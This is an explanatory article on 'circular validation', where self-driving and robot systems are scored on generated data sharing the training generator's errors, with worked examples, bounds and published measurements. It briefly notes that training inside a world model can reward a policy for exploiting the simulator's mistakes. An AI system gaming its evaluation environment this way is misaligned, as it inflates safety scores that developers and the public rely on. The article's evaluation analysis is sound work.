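# Circular validation: testing autonomous systems on data from the generative model that trained them

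## How one generative model comes to supply both training and test data

Circular validation means testing an autonomous system on generated data that has the same errors as its training data. It can happen when both datasets come from one generative model or from two related ones. The problem mainly affects self-driving cars and robots, whose developers need examples of events that are too rare or dangerous to record and can now generate them.

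The rarity of some crashes explains the demand for generated data. In the United States, a crash occurs about once every 535,000 miles, and 0.064% of crashes involve a tree, according to a report in *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International* on one generative model. A collision with a tree therefore occurs about once every 840 million miles. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs robotaxis in several American cities, has covered about a quarter of that distance in its whole driverless history, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

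### The system and its test

In an autonomous vehicle's software, a perception model detects and locates objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light). A policy chooses actions, such as steering and braking for a vehicle, or moving an arm and closing a gripper for a robot. Some developers keep the two separate, while others train a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera images directly into driving commands.

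A generator is a trained model that produces synthetic sensor data, scenes or traffic behaviour. A world model is a generator that also takes an agent's actions as input and predicts what happens next, so that a policy can act inside it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, write the prediction as a probability distribution, which in simplified notation is:

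$$P(S, R \mid C, A)$$

Here *C* is the context so far (what the agent has observed and done, and its goal), and *A* is the series of actions it may take next. Given these two, the model assigns probabilities to *S*, the states of the world that follow, and to *R*, a signal of how well the task is going at each step. The states can be video frames or more compact representations that don't look like pictures. A world foundation model is a large world model that developers first train on broad video and then adapt to driving or robotics. Wang and colleagues point out that convincing video is weak evidence that such a model predicts the effects of actions correctly. For example, a model can generate a plausible street but get wrong how the scene changes when the car brakes.

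For a long time, developers tested mostly by replay, in which the other vehicles follow their recorded paths regardless of what the car under test does. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) relays an example from Baidu, the Chinese technology company that operates the Apollo Go robotaxis. After a software update, a car changes lanes a second earlier than it did on the recorded drive. The test result is worthless because the replayed vehicles keep to their recorded paths, while real traffic would adjust to the earlier lane change.

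In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it sees next. A rollout is one run of a policy through a simulator or world model. A world model can generate very large numbers of rollouts without endangering anyone, and the same model can produce training data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists data production, policy training and policy evaluation as applications of video world models.

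### From driving logs to a score

A simplified pipeline runs as follows.

1. The developer's cars record ordinary driving, and engineers train a generator on those logs until its output resembles them.
2. The engineers ask the generator for scenes that the logs lack or seldom contain, such as a sudden cut-in on a wet road at night.
3. The perception model or the policy learns from these scenes, usually alongside real recordings.
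4. The engineers ask for a new batch of scenes, with new prompts or new random seeds (the random numbers from which a generator starts), and run the trained system through them.
5. Software counts the collisions, the missed objects or the completed trips, and a score comes out.

Suppose the logs hold so few cyclists towing child trailers that the generator leaves the trailer out. The system then practices only with the few trailers in the real recordings, because the generated training scenes contain none. The test scenes also lack trailers, so they won't reveal whether the system drives too close behind a bicycle towing one. Trailers are a shared blind spot, a kind of real situation that the training generator and the test generator both omit or get wrong. The inflation is the amount by which the system's score on the generated test exceeds the score it would earn on real roads with trailers.

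Training and test data can share a generator's errors even when they come from different models. In the closest case, the same weights produce both sets with different random seeds, so the test images are new but carry the same systematic errors. The two generators may also be fine-tuned versions of one base model, such as one adapted to produce training video and another adapted to respond to a driver's actions. Both keep much of what the base model learned in pretraining, along with many of its gaps. Even two models of different design share gaps if they learned from the same driving logs, because neither has seen what the fleet never recorded. How much a shared error shrinks as the models become less closely related has to be measured.

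A developer can also build both the tested system and the test generator from one foundation model. This links the two through the weights they started from, whether or not the tested system ever trained on a generated scene.

### What the developers describe

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single model, the Waymo Foundation Model, as the source of the Driver that controls the car, the Simulator that produces virtual worlds and the Critic that judges the driving. Engineers first adapt the foundation model to each of these tasks, which produces large "teacher" models. The teachers are too big to run in a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so engineers then distil each one into a smaller "student" by training a small model to reproduce what the large one does.

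Waymo says it uses the Simulator for both closed-loop training and closed-loop testing. In its "inner loop", the Driver practises in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. The outer loop begins on real roads, where the Critic flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data, and the Simulator and the Critic check the improvement before the safety review for release. The Driver, the Simulator used to train and test it, and the Critic that evaluates it all derive from the same model.

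Two months later, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. *Genie 3*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk by the model's makers, describes real-time interaction at 24 frames per second in scenes that stay consistent for minutes, and presents the model as an environment for training AI agents. Waymo (2026) says it trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the simulations with driving inputs, scene layouts or text, and the demonstrations include a tornado and an elephant. Waymo presents these simulations both as a way to prepare the Driver and as a more rigorous safety benchmark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes their purpose as training on edge cases.

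According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry are trained from scratch on the developer's own road data, while Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied body of video. This makes the simulator less dependent on the fleet's logs, and it may well be able to depict child trailers. But the broader training does not address errors peculiar to the simulator if the same simulator both trains and tests the Driver. Neither post explains how the simulator built from Genie 3 relates to the one Waymo derives from its own foundation model, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the Driver and its test are related. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. A suitable benchmark may not exist yet. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* finds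 none that gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical deployment.

In addition to simulation, Waymo reports closed-course validation and its driverless miles. A separate onboard layer also checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. In its 2026 post, Waymo acknowledges the weakness discussed here, crediting full autonomy with exposing situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over".

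Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, has built a series of generative models called GAIA. Wayve (2023) introduced GAIA-1 as the first generative world model designed for autonomous driving and trained it on its own road recordings. *GAIA-2* (2025) gives development, training and evaluation as the reasons for realistic simulation. GAIA-2 can also take as input the embeddings (numerical summaries of a scene) of a proprietary driving model, which is another way the driving software could influence the generated scenes. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that the team built GAIA to fill gaps in its recorded data with synthetic video of near-collisions and unpredictable pedestrians.

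GAIA-3 followed in December 2025, with testing as its main stated purpose. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, describes a 15-billion-parameter model, twice the size of GAIA-2, that can create safety-critical variants of a scene and render the same scene as a different vehicle's cameras would record it. James also relays the claim that early studies found simulated results close to those of real driving, without giving figures. The GAIA family as a whole has been used for both training and testing, but this does not establish that any one version has done both for the same driving model.

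Wayve also reports a good deal of real driving. A University of Cambridge article adapted from a company press release describes a tour in which a single AI Driver handled 90 cities in 90 days. Wayve and the University of Warwick are also partners in DriveSafeSim, a project with UK government money that studies whether tests in generative world models are valid evidence of safety.

Baidu is more emphatic about the testing role. Its chief R&D architect, Wang Liang, calls the company's world model, Apollo World, an "examiner". Yet Baidu also tests each new version of its driving model on real roads for an average of more than 700,000 kilometres, according to the head of the world-model team, as reported by Gasgoo. A safety operator sits in the car throughout, and Baidu releases the version to passengers only if no dangerous situation has occurred.

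In robotics, the shared base is a selling point. *Genie Envisioner* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to Google's Genie 3, aims to replace separate data-collection, training and evaluation stages with one platform. The team trained its video model, GE-Base, on about one million recorded episodes of two-armed robots, 2,967 hours in total. The policy, GE-Act, combines GE-Base with a smaller network that outputs arm movements. The simulator, GE-Sim, starts from a different training stage of GE-Base than GE-Act does and learns from the same dataset, with the recorded actions as input. The team also trained it on failed and clumsy attempts, without which a simulator might learn that every grasp succeeds.

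In a closed-loop test, the policy receives an instruction and a starting image and proposes a series of movements. GE-Sim generates video of the outcome, the policy receives that video as its next observation, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Liao and colleagues report a rate of thousands of episodes an hour on a computing cluster. They also present GE-Sim as a source of new data, since it can show one series of movements in many settings. The platform can therefore supply both training and test data, although the training procedure they describe for GE-Act relies on real demonstrations.

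Their comparisons with rival policies mostly used physical robots, which made sandwiches, poured tea and packed detergent from a conveyor belt. One of these experiments, in which the robot had to put a red cylinder into a paper cup, shows why developers build the policy and the simulator on the same base model. A policy that started from GE-Base and was further adapted to video of the task succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 15% for a policy with neither the base nor the adaptation. A developer who gave up the shared base to make the test more independent would lose some of that gain, unless only the simulator's base changed.

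### Leakage and the simulation gap

Circular validation is easy to confuse with leakage, in which test items enter the training set and the system can score well from memory. Keeping the two sets apart and searching for duplicates guards against leakage. Liao and colleagues kept them apart in the benchmark for their video models, whose ten tasks do not overlap with the pretraining tasks. A generator with a new random seed would normally pass such a check because it draws a fresh scene each time, but its habits recur in both sets. For example, it may draw trailers the same way in the training and test data, or fail to draw them in either.

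The simulation gap is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in reality. It affects even systems that have never trained on generated images, and it can raise or lower their simulation scores. If a generator renders wet asphalt strangely, a perception model trained on real camera images may make errors on it, and the lower score gives engineers a reason to investigate. A perception model trained on images from the same generator does well because its training data contained the same strange asphalt. Unrealistically polite simulated traffic would inflate both models' scores.

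The combinations of training and test data are these:

| Training data | Test data | Main threat to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Leakage, and situations that the fleet never met |
| Real | Generated | The simulation gap |
| Generated | Real | Too few rare events in the test |
| Generated | Generated | Circular validation, if the generators are related |

The third combination is usually called "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR), and the fourth "train on synthetic, test on synthetic" (TSTS). Developers seldom fit one row exactly, since they mix real and generated material in training and add road or robot trials to their simulated tests. Waymo's posts do not give the proportions. For a single trained system, the inflation is the TSTS score minus the TSTR score, provided that the real test covers the situations the system will meet.

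## Why the test misses a shared error, and how far scores are inflated

Inflation is the difference between two error rates, one on real data and one on generated data. Let $p$ be the distribution of real scenes with their correct labels, and $q$ the distribution of scenes and labels that the generator produces. A system $f$ takes an input $x$, such as a camera image, and returns an answer $f(x)$. A loss function $L$ compares the answer with the label $y$. For a pedestrian detector, the loss could be 1 for each pedestrian it misses and 0 for each one it finds. The real risk $R_p(f)$ and the generated risk $R_q(f)$ are the average losses under the two distributions:

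$$R_p(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[L(f(x), y)] \qquad R_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\,[L(f(x), y)]$$

The inflation is $R_p(f) - R_q(f)$. This matches the earlier definition for a score such as accuracy, which equals one minus the risk. A system that errs on 2% of generated scenes and 5% of real ones has its score inflated by three percentage points.

Engineers who train a system on generated data try to give it a low $R_q$. When they test it on new scenes from the same generator, they measure $R_q$ again. This shows whether the system has merely memorised its training scenes, but not how far $R_q$ is from $R_p$. Part of a low $R_q$ may come from learning the generator's mistakes. Training by trial and error inside a world model can widen the gap further, since it rewards a policy for exploiting those mistakes.

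### Omitted scenes, wrong appearance and wrong labels

Some real situations never appear in a generator's output, like the child trailers described earlier. Let $m$ be the share of real scenes that the generator omits. Write $R_M(f)$ for the system's average loss on the omitted scenes and $R_C(f)$ for its average loss on the scenes that the generator covers. If the generator reproduces the covered scenes faithfully, the real risk is $(1-m)R_C(f) + m R_M(f)$ and the generated risk is just $R_C(f)$. The inflation is therefore:

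$$R_p(f) - R_q(f) = m\,\bigl(R_M(f) - R_C(f)\bigr)$$

A system trained on $q$ gets no practice with the omitted scenes, so $R_M$ is likely to be high, but testing on $q$ does not measure it.

A generator can also produce the right situation with the wrong appearance. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the basic lidar model stops each beam at the first surface it meets, even window glass, which real lidar beams partly pass through. CARLA is a hand-built simulator, not a learned generator, but the consequence for a test is the same. A detector trained on these scans learns that car windows are solid, and a test from the same simulator won't expose the error because its cars have solid windows too. *Synth It Like KITTI* (Marcus, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the lidar model to let beams continue through glass, so that its detector would work on real scans. Image generators have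 similar faults. *ODGEN* (2024), which uses a diffusion model to make training images for object detectors, points to Stable Diffusion's poor rendering of text as a likely handicap on a dataset where text is common.

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, measured the effect of appearance separately from content. They passed real photographs through the autoencoders of three image generators. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, so the objects and layout stayed the same. Classifiers trained on the rebuilt photographs reached about 70% accuracy on untouched real ones, compared with 73.0% for a classifier trained on the originals. For classifiers given only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6% to below 38%. A test set rebuilt by the same autoencoder would contain the same distortion as the training set, so it would probably hide most of this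 loss.

Finally, a correct image may have a wrong label. Some parked cars in CARLA are part of the map and have no bounding boxes (the rectangles or cuboids that mark an object's position for training). Without a correction, a detector would learn to treat these cars as background, and the test would count a correct detection as a false alarm. Marcus and colleagues added the missing boxes. They also shrank the boxes of other vehicles to imitate how human annotators label real scans, and found such adjustments crucial for precision on real data.

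Wrong labels do more harm to a test than omissions. Suppose the generated images are perfect but a share $e$ of them carry the wrong label. A system that copies the generator's labels exactly has a generated risk of zero and a real risk of $e$, while a system that is always right about the real world has the reverse. The test therefore ranks the worse system first, whereas an omission only leaves part of the system's behaviour unmeasured.

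### A worked example

In some city, 95% of pedestrians have an ordinary outline and 5% have an unusual one, perhaps because they are carrying a large object or using a walking frame. The generator never draws the unusual outlines. A detector trained on its images finds 98% of ordinary pedestrians, both real and generated, but only 40% of the unusual ones. Its real recall, the share of all real pedestrians that it finds, is:

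$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.951$$

The detector's recall on generated scenes is 98%, because they contain only ordinary pedestrians. It misses 2% of generated pedestrians and 4.9% of real ones. Although this inflates recall by only 2.9 percentage points, a safety case built on the generated figure would understate the misses by a factor of almost two and a half. The harm also falls unevenly, with 5% of pedestrians accounting for about 61% of the misses.

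Running more generated tests does not correct the inflated score. With 1,000 generated pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 97.1% to 98.9%. With 100,000, it narrows to about 97.9% to 98.1%. Both intervals exclude the true value of 95.1%, and the larger test makes the wrong estimate look more certain. The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling from the generator, not for the difference between generated and real pedestrians. A random sample of 1,000 real pedestrians would give a wider interval, about 93.8% to 96.4%, but it would be centred on the true value.

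The same numbers show how engineers who rely on the generated test can choose the wrong detector. Suppose they add some real images to the training data, and detection of unusual pedestrians rises from 40% to 80% while detection of ordinary ones slips from 98% to 97.8%. Real recall improves from 95.1% to 96.9%, but generated recall falls by 0.2 points, which is more than chance would explain in a test with 100,000 pedestrians for each detector.

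### What can be proved about untested scenes

In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) formalise this problem for binary classifiers. They assume that real and generated data follow the same labelling rule, so their analysis does not cover wrong labels.

Their first result is that if the generator covers every real situation and makes none of them too rare, a classifier trained on its output approaches the best possible real accuracy as the data grow, provided that the type of classifier is flexible enough. Their second result is that if the generator omits part of the real world, a flexible enough type of classifier includes a version that is almost optimal on generated data and almost as bad as possible on the omitted part. This version differs from a good classifier only on scenes that the generator has zero probability of producing,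 so engineers can't tell the two apart using generated data, even with an unlimited supply.

Showing that the generated images are statistically close to real ones by the Wasserstein distance does not help either. This common measure is how far one would have to shift one distribution to turn it into another, and two distributions can be arbitrarily close on it and still have no image in common.

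Odunlami and colleagues then built such a classifier. They had a vision-language model caption 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then used the captions as prompts for four current image generators, which produced 32,200 generated counterparts. A network they trained to tell real images from generated ones did so almost perfectly, which suggests that the two sets overlap very little, however convincing the generated images look to people. They then trained classifiers on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. These classifiers mislabeled at most 0.5% of generated images and up to 99.25% of real ones.

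Odunlami and colleagues say that a classifier trained on inverted labels would almost certainly never arise in normal training. To see what normally happens, they trained 90 network architectures on generated images alone. Architectures with a lower error on generated images tended to have a lower error on real ones too. For images from one generator, Qwen-Image, a linear fit to the error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real images. This is good evidence that a circular test can help developers choose between network designs, but weaker evidence that it can show how well a design performs on real images, because the two errors can rise and fall together while the error on real images stays much higher.

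It is still unclear why ordinary networks behave better than the worst case, but part of the reason may be that their outputs change gradually between similar images. Odunlami and colleagues prove a guarantee for classifiers with this property, provided the correct answer also changes gradually. If such a classifier gets a generated image right, it also gets right any real image within a certain distance of it. The extra error on real images therefore cannot exceed the probability that a real image falls outside all of these neighbourhoods, which has to be estimated using real images.

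An older bound, which Ben-David and colleagues derived in 2010 for systems that move from one kind of data to another, has the same requirement. In simplified notation it is:

$$R_p(f) \le R_q(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(p,q) + \lambda$$

Here $d(p,q)$ measures how far the two distributions differ in ways that matter to this type of system. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single system of this type can achieve on both distributions, and it is large if their labels conflict. A circular test estimates only $R_q(f)$. Engineers need real images to estimate $d(p,q)$, and real labels to learn anything about $\lambda$. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about data from world models and digital twins (virtual copies of particular physical systems). It calls a test set from the real distribution the only reliable arbiter, but acknowledges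 that collecting one may require expensive trials on a physical robot.

### Comparing the four combinations of training and test data

A developer who has both real and generated data can train one system on each and test both systems on each. This adds two scores to TSTS and TSTR: train on real and test on real (TRTR), and train on real and test on synthetic (TRTS). The differences between the four scores are more informative than any single score.

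| Comparison | What the difference reveals |
|---|---|
| TSTS minus TSTR | The inflation of the circular test |
| TRTR minus TSTR | The real performance lost by training on generated data |
| TRTR minus TRTS | How much harder the generated test is than the real one for a system that never trained on generated data |
| TSTS minus TRTS | The advantage on the generated test of having trained on the same generator |

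TSTR and TRTS have been used for longer to evaluate the generator itself. *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks for Electronic Health Records* (2022) describes TSTR as one of the earlier ways to test whether synthetic data are useful, and warns that the results depend on which model the evaluator chooses to train. *Augmenting Physiological Time Series Data* (2019), a study of sleep apnoea detection, explains why an evaluator needs both scores. If a generator suffers from mode collapse, meaning that it keeps producing a few typical examples, a classifier trained on real data recognises them easily and TRTS is high, but a classifier trained on those few examples does poorly on real data, so TSTR is much lower. The study combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high.

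A high TRTS score is therefore poor evidence that a generated test covers the real world. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025), however, argues that generated data can be used to estimate a model's real error. It cites earlier work that predicted a model's test error using images from generative adversarial networks (GANs) trained on the same training set as the model. That setting is closer to TRTS than to TSTS because, although the generator may have gaps, the tested model did not learn from its output. The earlier work's success therefore doesn't show that a circular test would be accurate.

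### Inflation measured on tables of data

*Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar, 2023) provides the most detailed measurements of circular testing. It mainly uses tabular data, in which each example is a row of values such as a patient's age and diagnosis. The paper focuses on researchers who receive a synthetic dataset in place of confidential records and have no real data to check against. They would normally split the synthetic dataset into a training part and a test part, which is the simplest form of circular validation.

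The experiments used six datasets. Two were artificial two-dimensional patterns, Moons and Circles. The other four were breast cancer cases, US census records for predicting income (Adult Income), prostate cancer records from the SEER registry, and Covid-19 records from Mexico. The generator was CTGAN, a GAN for tabular data. In a GAN, one network produces examples while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing.

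For the main test of evaluation methods, they left out the breast cancer data and proceeded as follows.

1. They split the real data into a training set and a held-out test set.
2. They trained 20 CTGANs on the real training set, each from a different random seed and with 5,000 examples.
3. Each CTGAN produced a synthetic dataset of 5,000 examples, of which 80% served for training and 20% for testing.
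4. They trained a small neural network on the training part of one synthetic dataset.
5. They tested it on the test part of the same dataset, on the test parts from the other generators, and on the held-out real data.

They repeated the last two steps for all 20 datasets and averaged the results.

| Dataset | Real test (TSTR) | Same generator (TSTS) | Other generators | Inflation of TSTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
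| Moons | 0.775 | 0.892 | 0.753 | 0.117 |
| Circles | 0.508 | 0.819 | 0.506 | 0.311 |
| Adult Income | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.775 | −0.001 |
| SEER | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.769 | 0.166 |
| Covid-19 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.815 | −0.080 |
| Mean | 0.738 | 0.841 | 0.724 | 0.103 |

On Circles, the network did no better than guessing on real data, but its circular score made it look like a useful classifier. The average inflation was about 0.10. On Adult Income there was almost none, and on Covid-19 the circular score was too low by 0.08. The results also varied a lot between runs. On Moons, for example, the standard deviation of the real score was 0.14, larger than the inflation.

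Van Breugel and colleagues attribute the inflation to overfitting in the generator, which they describe as a form of data leakage. A generator that overfits picks up accidental patterns in its limited real data and reproduces them in both the training and test sets, so learning them raises the classifier's score. To check this, they varied the size of the generator on the SEER data. When the generator was too small to fit the data well, the circular score was slightly too low. As the generator grew and began to overfit, the circular score rose well above the real one.

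A second experiment on SEER used random forests, a type of classifier that combines many decision trees. Real accuracy was similar for shallow and deep generators, so neither produced clearly better training data. Circular accuracy, however, was much higher for the deep ones, so a developer who used it to choose a generator would have seen a false improvement.

The circular test was also unreliable for choosing a classifier. Van Breugel and colleagues trained seven types of model on synthetic SEER data and ranked them by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On real data, logistic regression, the simplest model, came first with 0.869, and XGBoost, a more flexible one, came fourth with 0.838. The circular test swapped them, putting XGBoost first with 0.885 and logistic regression fourth with 0.866. The circular score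 was almost exactly right for logistic regression but 0.082 too high for the deepest neural network. Flexible models can copy more of the generator's peculiarities, so they gain more from a test that contains them. The effect grew as the synthetic dataset increased from 500 to 20,000 examples. The differences between models are small relative to the variation between runs, so the exact order matters less than the tendency to overrate flexible models.

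This result can be reconciled with the finding of Odunlami and colleagues that circular and real errors are correlated across 90 architectures. A circular test can separate very weak designs from strong ones, where the differences are large, and still misrank a few good candidates, where they are small. Late in a project, developers usually have to choose among such close candidates. The generators also differ, since a CTGAN trained on 5,000 examples can overfit in ways that a large image generator may not.

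Testing on the other generators' data removed most of the inflation and restored the correct ranking of all seven models, but the scores were still inaccurate. With all 20 generators, they were too low on four of the five datasets, though only slightly on Circles, and still too high on SEER. On Covid-19, the error was larger than in the circular test. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute the underestimates to disagreement between generators. The boundary between classes falls in a slightly different place in each generator's data, so a classifier that learned one boundary scores lower on the others. However, all of the generators learned from the same real records, so any error they shared would remain in the test data.

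Their results on small groups are as relevant to road safety as the averages. On the Covid-19 data, a classifier trained on one synthetic dataset was about as accurate overall as one trained on real data, but it did worse on most minority categories of patients. A generator has the fewest examples to learn from in such groups, just as a driving generator has few recordings of unusual road users.

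The paper also includes a preliminary experiment on two sets of small images, with training data generated by a diffusion model. It reports only scores on real images, so it does not measure how much testing on generated images inflates scores.

### Inflation measured on images

Adamkiewicz and colleagues provide that measure. They chose 200 ImageNet classes, generated 500 training images per class with each of 13 text-to-image models, and trained a standard classifier on each set. They then tested each classifier on real photographs and on new images from the model that generated its training data. For five of the models, they also trained object detectors and scored them by average precision (AP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The results for those five models, in per cent, were as follows:

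| Generator and year | Accuracy, real test | Accuracy, own test | AP, real test | AP, own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4 | 92.6 | 11.0 | 47.7 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 | 6.5 | 50.1 |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7 | 93.3 | 6.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 | 3.1 | 69.5 |

Training on real photographs gave 73.0% accuracy and an AP of 20.2 on the real test. The circular test inflated accuracy by 21 to 89 percentage points across the 13 generators. The three generators with the highest accuracy on the circular test had the three lowest accuracies on the real test. A circular test would therefore have been a very poor way to choose a generator, and more misleading for newer, more photorealistic ones.

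Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy on real images to two of the errors described above. The newer models produce a narrow range of attractive, typical pictures, often with the object centred against a plain or blurred background, and omit many kinds of real photograph. They also render textures and fine detail poorly. Classifiers trained and tested on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove texture, transferred better to real images. Classifiers trained on real images recognised the generated ones comparatively well, as expected from a collapsed generator.

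Inflation in driving tests will probably be less than 88 points, because the detection experiment used images generated from class names alone. With detailed captions based on real photographs, the generated images became more varied and the classifiers did better on real data. A driving generator usually receives much more guidance, such as a road layout and the positions of other vehicles, and its developer has trained it on road recordings. Most developers also mix real recordings into the training data. But even Stable Diffusion 1.5, which gave the best real accuracy of the 13 generators, had an inflation of 34 points, so moderate realism does not prevent inflation.

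### Measurements on driving scenes

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation*, compared all four combinations on driving images. Their real datasets were KITTI and BDD100K. Their synthetic dataset was Virtual KITTI, which recreates five drives from KITTI in the game engine Unity, in clear, cloudy, foggy and rainy conditions. They trained the same object detector, YOLOv5s, to find vehicles, separately on 7,400 images from each dataset, and tested each trained version on all three datasets. They measured performance by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

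| Tested on | Trained on Virtual KITTI | Trained on KITTI | Trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI | 0.936 | 0.759 | 0.885 |
| KITTI | 0.618 | 0.985 | 0.642 |
| BDD100K | 0.365 | 0.256 | 0.712 |

The detector trained on Virtual KITTI scored 0.936 on new images from Virtual KITTI and 0.618 on KITTI, an inflation of 0.318. On BDD100K the inflation was 0.571. Virtual KITTI is a deliberate copy of KITTI streets, so the 0.318 figure comes from a fairly favourable case.

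The table also shows that such gaps can occur between two real datasets. The detector trained on KITTI scored 0.985 on KITTI but only 0.256 on BDD100K, where it did worse than the detector trained on the synthetic copy. A test on real images from one city and one camera can therefore badly overstate how well a detector will work in another city or with another camera. The split between training and test images may also have raised some of the high scores. Song and colleagues describe how they equalised the sizes of the sets, but they do not mention keeping all frames from a drive in the same set, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

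From these scores, Song and colleagues calculate how well performance carries over between datasets by dividing the score on a real test set by the score on the synthetic one. This gives 0.618/0.936, or 0.66, for KITTI and 0.39 for BDD100K. Each ratio is the share of the circular score that remains on real images. A weighted average of the two gives a "simulation quality" of 0.49. Each weight depends on how well a detector trained on that real dataset does on the synthetic images, relative to its own test set. The detector trained on BDD100K did better on Virtual KITTI than on BDD100K itself, so BDD100K gets more weight than KITTI, even though Virtual KITTI copies KITTI. High transfer in that direction may only mean that the synthetic scenes are easy. A second average, "transfer quality", weights the real datasets by how well they transfer to each other and comes to 0.45. The individual ratios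 are more informative than either average.

Human modellers built Virtual KITTI with a rendering engine, so its errors differ from those of a learned generator. Marcus and colleagues also used a conventional simulator for their lidar detector, which generalised well to KITTI and, after fine-tuning on a small portion of real data, almost matched a detector trained on the full real dataset. We found no published study that trained a driving detector on a generative model's output and then tested it on both data from that model and real data. Such a study may exist, and companies may have unpublished results. For now, we don't know how much scores are inflated in the case that matters most here. The measurements on tables, ImageNet pictures and rendered streets show that the inflation can be large, but they differ too much from one another to give a figure for a driving system.

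### When a circular score is not too high

A circular score can be accurate, or even too low. The generator's errors may not matter for the task. A vehicle detector, for example, probably performs no worse if the clouds in its training images have the wrong shape. A system may also handle situations that were missing from its training data. In the formula for omissions, the inflation is zero if the loss on omitted scenes equals the loss on covered ones, however many scenes the generator omits.

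The score is too low when the generated test is harder than reality. A generator that blurs the difference between classes, as an underfitted one does, makes some test examples impossible to classify correctly. That may have happened with the Covid-19 data, where the circular score was 0.832 and the score on real data was 0.912. Developers also make tests harder on purpose by requesting sudden cut-ins, night scenes and heavy rain far more often than these occur on the road, and a system can do worse on such a test than in ordinary traffic.

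A harder test does not remove a shared blind spot, though. Suppose the engineers in the pedestrian example put half of the generated pedestrians in thick fog, where the detector finds 90% of them instead of 98%. The generated recall is then 94%, slightly below the real recall of 95.1% in a city with almost no fog. The generated score no longer overstates the detector's real recall, but the detector still misses 60% of pedestrians with unusual outlines, and the generated test contains none of them. Close agreement between a generated score and a real one, as on the Adult Income data, can also come from errors that cancel. To rule this out, engineers have to compare the two scores separately for each kind of situation, including the rare ones.

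## How much independence a second generator gives

Generating the test scenes with a different model can remedy a circular test only where that model is right about something the training generator got wrong. For example, if the training generator leaves out child trailers, another generator may include them, and a system that drives too close to them will lose points. When van Breugel and colleagues tested across separately trained generators, most of the average inflation disappeared, but all of those generators had learned from the same records.

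Software engineers faced this problem decades ago when they tried to protect aircraft and nuclear reactors from programming errors. Some had separate teams write the same program, ran the versions side by side and compared the outputs. If the versions failed independently, two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together only once in a million. The theory and experiments that tested whether versions fail independently apply to generators with few changes.

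### Why separately built generators fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, assume that some inputs are harder than others and define an input's difficulty as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. To apply this to generators, let $x$ be a type of real situation, such as a cyclist towing a trailer, and let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a generator misrenders $x$, either by drawing it wrongly or never drawing it. The probability is taken over all the generators that developers might plausibly have built for the job.

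If two teams build their generators separately, the chance that both misrender a given type $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the types, weighted by how often they occur on the road, gives:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the expected result if failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every type of situation is equally hard. Two teams that never communicate will therefore still tend to fail on the same situations.

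Suppose there are 100 equally common types of situation. Ten are hard, with $\theta = 0.41$, and 90 are easy, with $\theta = 0.01$. On average a generator misrenders 5% of the types:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = 0.10 \times 0.41 + 0.90 \times 0.01 = 0.05$$

Independent failures would coincide on 0.25% of types. The actual figure is almost seven times as high:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = 0.10 \times 0.41^2 + 0.90 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0169$$

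The test generator is wrong on only 5% of types overall, but it is wrong 34% of the time where the training generator is wrong (0.0169 / 0.05 = 0.34). This is because an error by the training generator usually means the situation is hard. About 82% of its errors fall on the ten hard types, where the test generator has a 41% chance of also being wrong.

The second generator is still worth having, since it correctly renders about two thirds of the situations that the first renders incorrectly. But a developer who assumed the two generators' errors were independent would expect it to render 95% of those situations correctly.

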